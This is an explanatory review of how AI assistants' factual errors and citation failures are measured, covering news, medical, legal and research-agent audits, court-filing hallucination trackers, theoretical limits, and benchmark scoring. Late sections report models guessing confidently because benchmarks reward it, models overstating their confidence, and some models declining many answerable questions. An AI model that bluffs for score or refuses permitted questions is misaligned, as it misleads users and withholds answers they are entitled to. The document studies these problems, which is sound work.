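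The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses and at least a minor problem in 81%. The breakdown below, partly calculated from the published counts, shows the share of responses with each kind of significant problem. The share for quotations is based only on responses that contained a quotation.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual errors | Quotations | Context |
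|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. Its poor overall result comes mostly from sourcing problems, which include giving no direct source as well as citing a page that doesn't support the claim. Someone who wants correct facts would therefore rank the four products differently from someone who wants to check them. When the EBU counted factual errors and misquotations together, all four had rates between 18% and 22%.

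Some errors would have passed a groundedness check. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article that supported this but was from 2006.

The grades don't show where in the product an error arose. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death, so it had the right information but still answered incorrectly. ChatGPT cited an irrelevant source, the Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Its search may have found nothing better, or the model may have failed to use better results. These faults need different fixes, but an outsider who sees only the answer can't tell which one occurred.

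The 45% figure also depends on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance, so few concerned breaking news, where assistants are known to struggle. They also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use against AI companies and asked the assistants to use their articles where possible, so ordinary users may get answers based on worse sources.

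Graders can also be too strict or too lenient. Project teams rechecked every problem a journalist had rated as significant, which would remove false alarms but not find errors the journalists had missed. The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers. Hiding the assistants' names prevents graders from favouring one of the four, but they could still be too harsh on all of them.

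The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare results over six months. The share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 responses to 37% of 237. The drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the questions had changed, and for three of the four assistants the BBC had switched product versions, for example from ChatGPT Enterprise to the free version. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

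The products also changed before readers saw the results. The tests took place in May and June 2025, when free users of ChatGPT got GPT-4o by default. By 16 October, days before publication, the default was GPT-5. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which also cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. The 45% figure fairly describes four products in mid-2025, but it does not estimate what people who use chatbots for news get now.

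In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a smaller test of newer products. They put 30 questions built on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU had left Google's version of these summaries out of its study because they often didn't appear for its questions, though many people see them without asking for them. NPR's questions were meant to mislead, so the test doesn't measure how often these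 products get ordinary facts, such as dates, wrong.

### Medicine and law

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of medical answers from seven models. The audit system, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to split each answer into statements and check them against the pages the answer cites. The models answered 800 common medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

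GPT-4o with web search was one of the better systems, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If the unsupported statements were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). About half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have clustered in particular answers. A system that could detect and withhold those answers would remove many unsupported statements at once.

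The team checked its model grader against doctors who read a sample of the pairs. The grader agreed with the doctors' consensus about 88% of the time, roughly as often as the doctors agreed with one another. This makes the large gaps between models credible, but a difference of a few points could come from the grader's mistakes.

Legal research tools are supposed to have an advantage because they search a curated library of cases and statutes instead of the open web. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested this by putting more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. The study counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. A correct statement with no citation counted as incomplete. By this rule, the answer about the Eiffel Tower is a hallucination because it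 cites page C, which does not support it. The missing link for Paris alone would only make the answer incomplete.

The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Many of the questions were deliberately hard, and some contained a false premise, so the rate in a lawyer's daily work could be lower. The tests date from 2024, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same range, in the present tense, as the rate for such systems. A subscriber would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the rate has changed.

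### Research agents

Research agents write long reports with dozens of links, and few users will check every link. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search products and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. The questions were 168 debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions contributed by experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

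Scripts collected each answer and its links from the product's website, and GPT-5 split the answer into statements. It then judged every combination of statement and source, about 80,000 in all. The team calculated several scores from these judgments, three of which concern support:

- *Citation accuracy* is the same as citation precision. In the Eiffel example it is 3/4.
- *Citation thoroughness* is the share of all supporting pairs of statement and page that the answer actually cites. The listed pages offer five such pairs and the answer cites three, so it is 3/5.
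- *Unsupported statements* is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed pages supports, whether or not the answer cites them. Only the statement about the owner fails, so it is 1/4.

The last measure is more forgiving than citation recall, which fails two of the four statements. These are the results for the five research agents:

| Agent | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
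|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| YouChat | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

GPT-5's report was the best supported and by far the longest. With a citation accuracy of 79% and about 1.4 citations per statement, it would still contain around 40 bad citations.

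Some of the other figures are hard to accept. According to the published averages, a Perplexity report had about seven relevant statements, and its sources supported only 0.2 of them. But it also had about six citations, of which 3.5 supported their statements. Both results can be right only if most of the supporting citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant, a label meant for remarks such as "That's a great question!". The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. For the GPT-5 agent, three different measures are all exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

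The judge, GPT-5, adds more uncertainty. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs, which would mean 81% agreement if the judge and the people had both used each label half the time. GPT-5 also judged its own reports, and a preference for its own wording could have widened the gap, though probably not from a few points to more than 40.

Venkit's team also checked whether answers to the debate questions gave both sides, which a report with perfect citations can still fail to do. The share that gave only one side ranged from 55% for GPT-5's agent to 95% for Copilot's.

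### Weak and missing sources

A page that supports a statement is of little use if the page is wrong. In one of the EBU's examples, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Its answer quoted a Radio France comedy segment as evidence and linked to a video from a different publisher that contained none of the information.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims from five subjects that attract misinformation. They rated the credibility of the websites each assistant cited and, separately, whether the cited pages supported the answer. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive subjects. In the DeepTRACE results, by contrast, Perplexity's agent had the highest share of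 unsupported statements. The two studies used different questions and different modes of the product, but their results are compatible because an assistant can cite a credible page that doesn't support its answer.

Credibility ratings usually apply to a whole website, so they are only a rough guide to a single page. For example, the BBC is a credible publisher, and its 2006 article on bird flu was presumably sound when it appeared, but the article may now be out of date.

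For about 15% of the links in the DeepTRACE study, the software could not read the page because it was behind a paywall or no longer available. Venkit's team left these pages out, so a statement whose only support was in a subscription journal would count as unsupported. The audit therefore overstates the problem for users who have access to that journal. A companion toolkit to the EBU's news study lists hard-to-access sources and invented links as separate errors. The distinction matters because a paywalled page, unlike an invented one, may still support the claim.

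### Developers' measurements on user traffic

Developers can see what people ask their models, while outside auditors have to guess. For the *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025, OpenAI sampled prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had its models answer them with web search switched on. A grading model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. It found at least one major error in 11.6% of the responses from GPT-5's fast version, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. The version that reasons before answering had 78% fewer such responses than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

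This approach avoids unrealistic questions. It also lets a developer test a model before release, whereas the EBU's results appeared after ChatGPT had changed its default model. The weak point is the grader: when people independently judged claims it had extracted, they agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, much as Google DeepMind had concluded about SAFE. Because people disagreed with a quarter of the verdicts they checked, the 11.6% figure could be far from the true rate. The comparison between the two models is more reliable if the grader makes the same mistakes on both.

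Outsiders can't test that condition because they can't see the prompts or responses, so they don't know how many prompts asked for facts. If half of them asked for poems or computer code, the error rate on factual questions could be nearly twice the published rate. OpenAI has good reason to keep its users' conversations private, but it could run the same grader on public questions and let others inspect the verdicts to see how strict the grader is.

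### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and litigants have submitted court documents that cite cases which don't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Hobbs and Hinson put the November total at 2,292, from more than 40 countries. By 23 November it was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

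The database includes a case if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out cases where this was only alleged, with some exceptions at Charlotin's discretion. Each court case counts once, however many errors it involved. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation. Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

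These totals can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI. The number of cases in the database is the product of four unknowns: the number of such documents, the share containing invented material, the share of those that a court notices and writes about, and the share of those decisions that reach Charlotin. Even if every decision reached him, 2,000 cases could come from 100,000 documents, if 4% contained invented material and courts caught half of those, or from 2 million documents, if 0.5% contained invented material and courts caught a fifth of those.

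Charlotin thinks the total is not very large. It is small compared with the volume of litigation, but the database can't include invented citations that nobody noticed.

The same difficulty arises in determining who makes these errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In an analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. These lawyers may check their work less often or use cheaper tools. But solo and small practices are also common, and a large firm may have staff who catch an invented case before it reaches the judge. Comparing error rates would require knowing how much each group uses AI.

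The trend is hard to interpret. Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible, especially as lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

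However, part of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly over its three months, only about 710 cases in the quarterly figures date from after 17 May. The other 170 or so would be older cases that Charlotin found late. Counts for recent quarters would then always be too low at first. The fourth-quarter count, which implies a daily rate barely half that of the third, is probably the least complete. Courts may also take longer to notice that a lawyer has misdescribed a real case than that a lawyer has cited one that doesn't exist. If models now misdescribe real cases more often and invent cases less often, the count would fall faster than the number of errors.

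Researchers can count invented references more reliably in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in a large collection and not just those that someone complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. That is 0.13% of all the references, but the collection also includes papers from before language models were common, so the rate for 2025 alone must be higher. Invented references were especially common among small teams and early-career authors, and unlike the figures for small law firms, this comparison doesn't depend on who got caught.

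## What can be proved about errors, detection and scoring

Audits count the errors a product makes but can't show whether its developers could have avoided them. Mathematicians have studied that question in simplified settings where every statement is clearly true or false. In their results, "error" and "hallucination" mean a false statement, regardless of what any document says.

### Facts that appear only once

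Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on the error rate of a *base model*, one that has learned only to predict text and has had no further training to make it helpful or accurate. The limit concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. The proof assumes that:

- the training documents are independent random samples, contain no errors and state at most one such fact each;
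- the model writes without a prompt;
- the model is calibrated, so statements that it generates one time in a million appear, on average, about one time in a million in real text;
- the statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Suppose half of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about half of the facts in any new text will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model reproduces these proportions, so about half of its statements must be new. But it can't distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of its new statements are false.

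For at least 99% of possible training sets, the exact limit is

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, half of the facts seen once, perfect calibration and a million false possibilities for each true fact, the error rate is at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. A miscalibration of 0.2 would lower the limit to 29%.

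The limit is close to zero for facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Most published papers are listed in many places, such as other papers' references and their authors' CVs, so the limit does not make invented references like those Yin counted unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to remember every title. The limit also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

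### Why writing is at least as hard as checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more general result that covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". It compares writing with a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. One can turn any language model into a checker for this test by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

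error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model writes the statements that the checker accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof adds up the checker's two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write them more than 10% of the time.
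2. Suppose the checker also rejects 10% of the valid text. The model then writes rejected statements about 10% of the time too, give or take δ. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of them are therefore errors.
3. Each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so the checker's error rate is 10%. The model's error rate in writing is the sum of the two parts, about 20%.

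A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A calibrated model whose checker is wrong 10% of the time would give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time.

A model can also fail for reasons other than missing facts. The paper gives the example of an old type of model that sees only the last two words. When it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it can't see the pronoun. It therefore treats both sentences alike and chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

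Base models tend to have a small δ because the usual training objective pushes it towards zero. If δ were large, the model could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training uses different objectives and can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program makes no errors if it uses a table of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It satisfies the inequality because its δ is large.

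### Detecting errors from true examples alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector can determine whether a model ever produces a false statement. The detector knows a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but not which world it is in. It sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After seeing each true statement, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually become right and stay right, however long that takes.

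A simple case, with statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, shows why this can be impossible. In World 1 only statement 1 is true, in World 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one additional world, every statement is true. The model produces every statement, so it makes errors in every world except that one.

Suppose an adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. This could be World 1, so the detector must eventually answer that the model makes errors. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector gives that answer again, then does the same with statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so this is the world where everything is true and the model makes no errors. But the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely many times, so it has failed.

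Mark Gold found the same difficulty in 1967 when he studied whether someone who hears only correct sentences can work out which language they belong to. A learner whose guess is too narrow will soon hear a sentence it excludes, but no correct sentence will show that a guess is too broad. A child who thinks "goed" is a word will never hear a correct sentence that rules it out. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for exactly the collections of worlds that a learner could identify from true examples, and few infinite collections qualify. A learner that has identified the world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can identify the world by testing each candidate as if it were a model. The examples rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one.

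The difficulty disappears if the detector also sees every false statement, labelled as false. It can then wait to report an error until one of those statements is one that the model produces. In World 5, statement 6 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector is right from then on. In the world where everything is true, no such label appears, so the detector correctly reports no error.

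Karbasi's team presents this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support is limited because the proof assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. A real detector has to judge statements nobody has labelled, and Seo's team found that some of the labels it learns from are wrong. The negative result rules out a detector guaranteed to succeed in every world, but not a useful one that catches most errors.

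None of the three results shows that a model must misreport a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because software could compare the model's text with the document and discard the mistakes. In practice, even the best checkers on LLM-AggreFact have a balanced accuracy of only about 80%.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but Kalai's team argues that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining.

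Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, but gives users 36 false answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for declining, and Kalai's team found the same for nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed.

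Such scoring certainly rewards guessing. The argument that it explains much of the guessing in released models is plausible given developers' incentives, but the paper doesn't test this by training models under different scoring rules.

### A penalty for errors

Kalai's team proposes adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

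p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should decline. With t at 0.5, the same model should answer:

| Confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
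|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

### How three short-answer benchmarks treat "I don't know"

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, that each have a single short answer. Models answer from memory, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is an F1 that uses the share of attempted questions answered correctly as precision and the share of all questions answered correctly as recall. If c replies are correct, i are incorrect and n are not attempted, the F1 is 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

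This score still encourages guessing. Wei's team at OpenAI points out that a model should always guess if it is at least 50% sure, but guessing also helps at lower confidence. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, attempting it adds 1 to the score's denominator and, on average, 2p to its numerator, so a guess helps whenever p is more than half the current score. A model with an F1 of 56% gains from guessing whenever it is more than 28% sure.

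*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions. It keeps the F1 score but has clearer rules for hedged replies. "Probably Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as an answer, while a list of possible names with no choice among them counts as not attempted. The table gives some of the September 2025 results in percent. Two further columns, calculated from these results, subtract 1 or 3 points for each error.

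| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last of the four models by F1, third when each error loses 1 point, and first when each error loses 3. At the highest penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than all four. But the models weren't told about these penalties, and might have declined more often if they had been.

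FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions based on what users search for, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. Its main score is plain accuracy, so guessing can only raise it, though Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declines to answer. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% and declined only 1.4% of the questions. o3 ranked above GPT-5, with 57.0% against 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, so per 100 questions it gave 1.3 more right answers and about ten more wrong ones.

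AA-Omniscience does subtract points for errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and the score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

which corresponds to a t of 0.5. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was below the 39% of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mostly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

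The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. About 49% of all GPT-5's replies were wrong, but its hallucination rate was 81% because the calculation leaves out correct answers.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and renamed the index the Net Score. Most models' scores fell as a result, so new scores can't be compared with those from the launch. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the new version and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking uses only accuracy, so it doesn't show which model is better at declining to answer.

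Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its general index of model ability, which is close to what Kalai's team wanted. Raschka reports that accuracy contributes 10% of that index and the non-hallucination rate 5%. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest. If the index simply adds the two weighted rates, another guess raises that model's expected score only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be correct.

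### Objections to penalties

Wei's team calls the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", and the SimpleQA Verified results show that changing the penalty can reverse a ranking. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai's team agrees that matching penalties to real harm is impractical, but argues that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if the instructions state it, because a model can then adjust its caution, and one model could be the best at every penalty. If the instructions don't state it, a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to suit the penalty used. Evaluators can also make the choice matter less by testing each model with several penalties.

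*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but it doesn't disclose this penalty to the products it tests. It aims to measure how they behave for ordinary customers, who don't state a penalty either. This is reasonable for choosing a product, but a low score may mean that the developer chose a different balance between answering and abstaining, not that the product is bad at detecting its likely errors.

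Penalties for wrong answers could also produce models that decline too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. On AA-Omniscience, a model that declined everything would have scored zero and ranked fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. FACTS Grounding avoids the problem by disqualifying evasive answers, but each of its questions comes with a document that should contain the answer. A model answering from memory may be right to decline.

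A better safeguard is to report separately how often a model declines questions it should answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this by mixing answerable questions with ones a model should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of the answerable ones. A penalty alone would not show whether a model scored low because it guesses too often or because it lacks knowledge.

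The rule also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei's team asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, it will answer under a target of 75% and lose points on average. The team then asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the share of replies that gave the most common answer roughly matched the chance that this answer was right. Agreement among samples, which semantic entropy also measures, could therefore help determine when a model should decline, except where it gives the same wrong answer every time.
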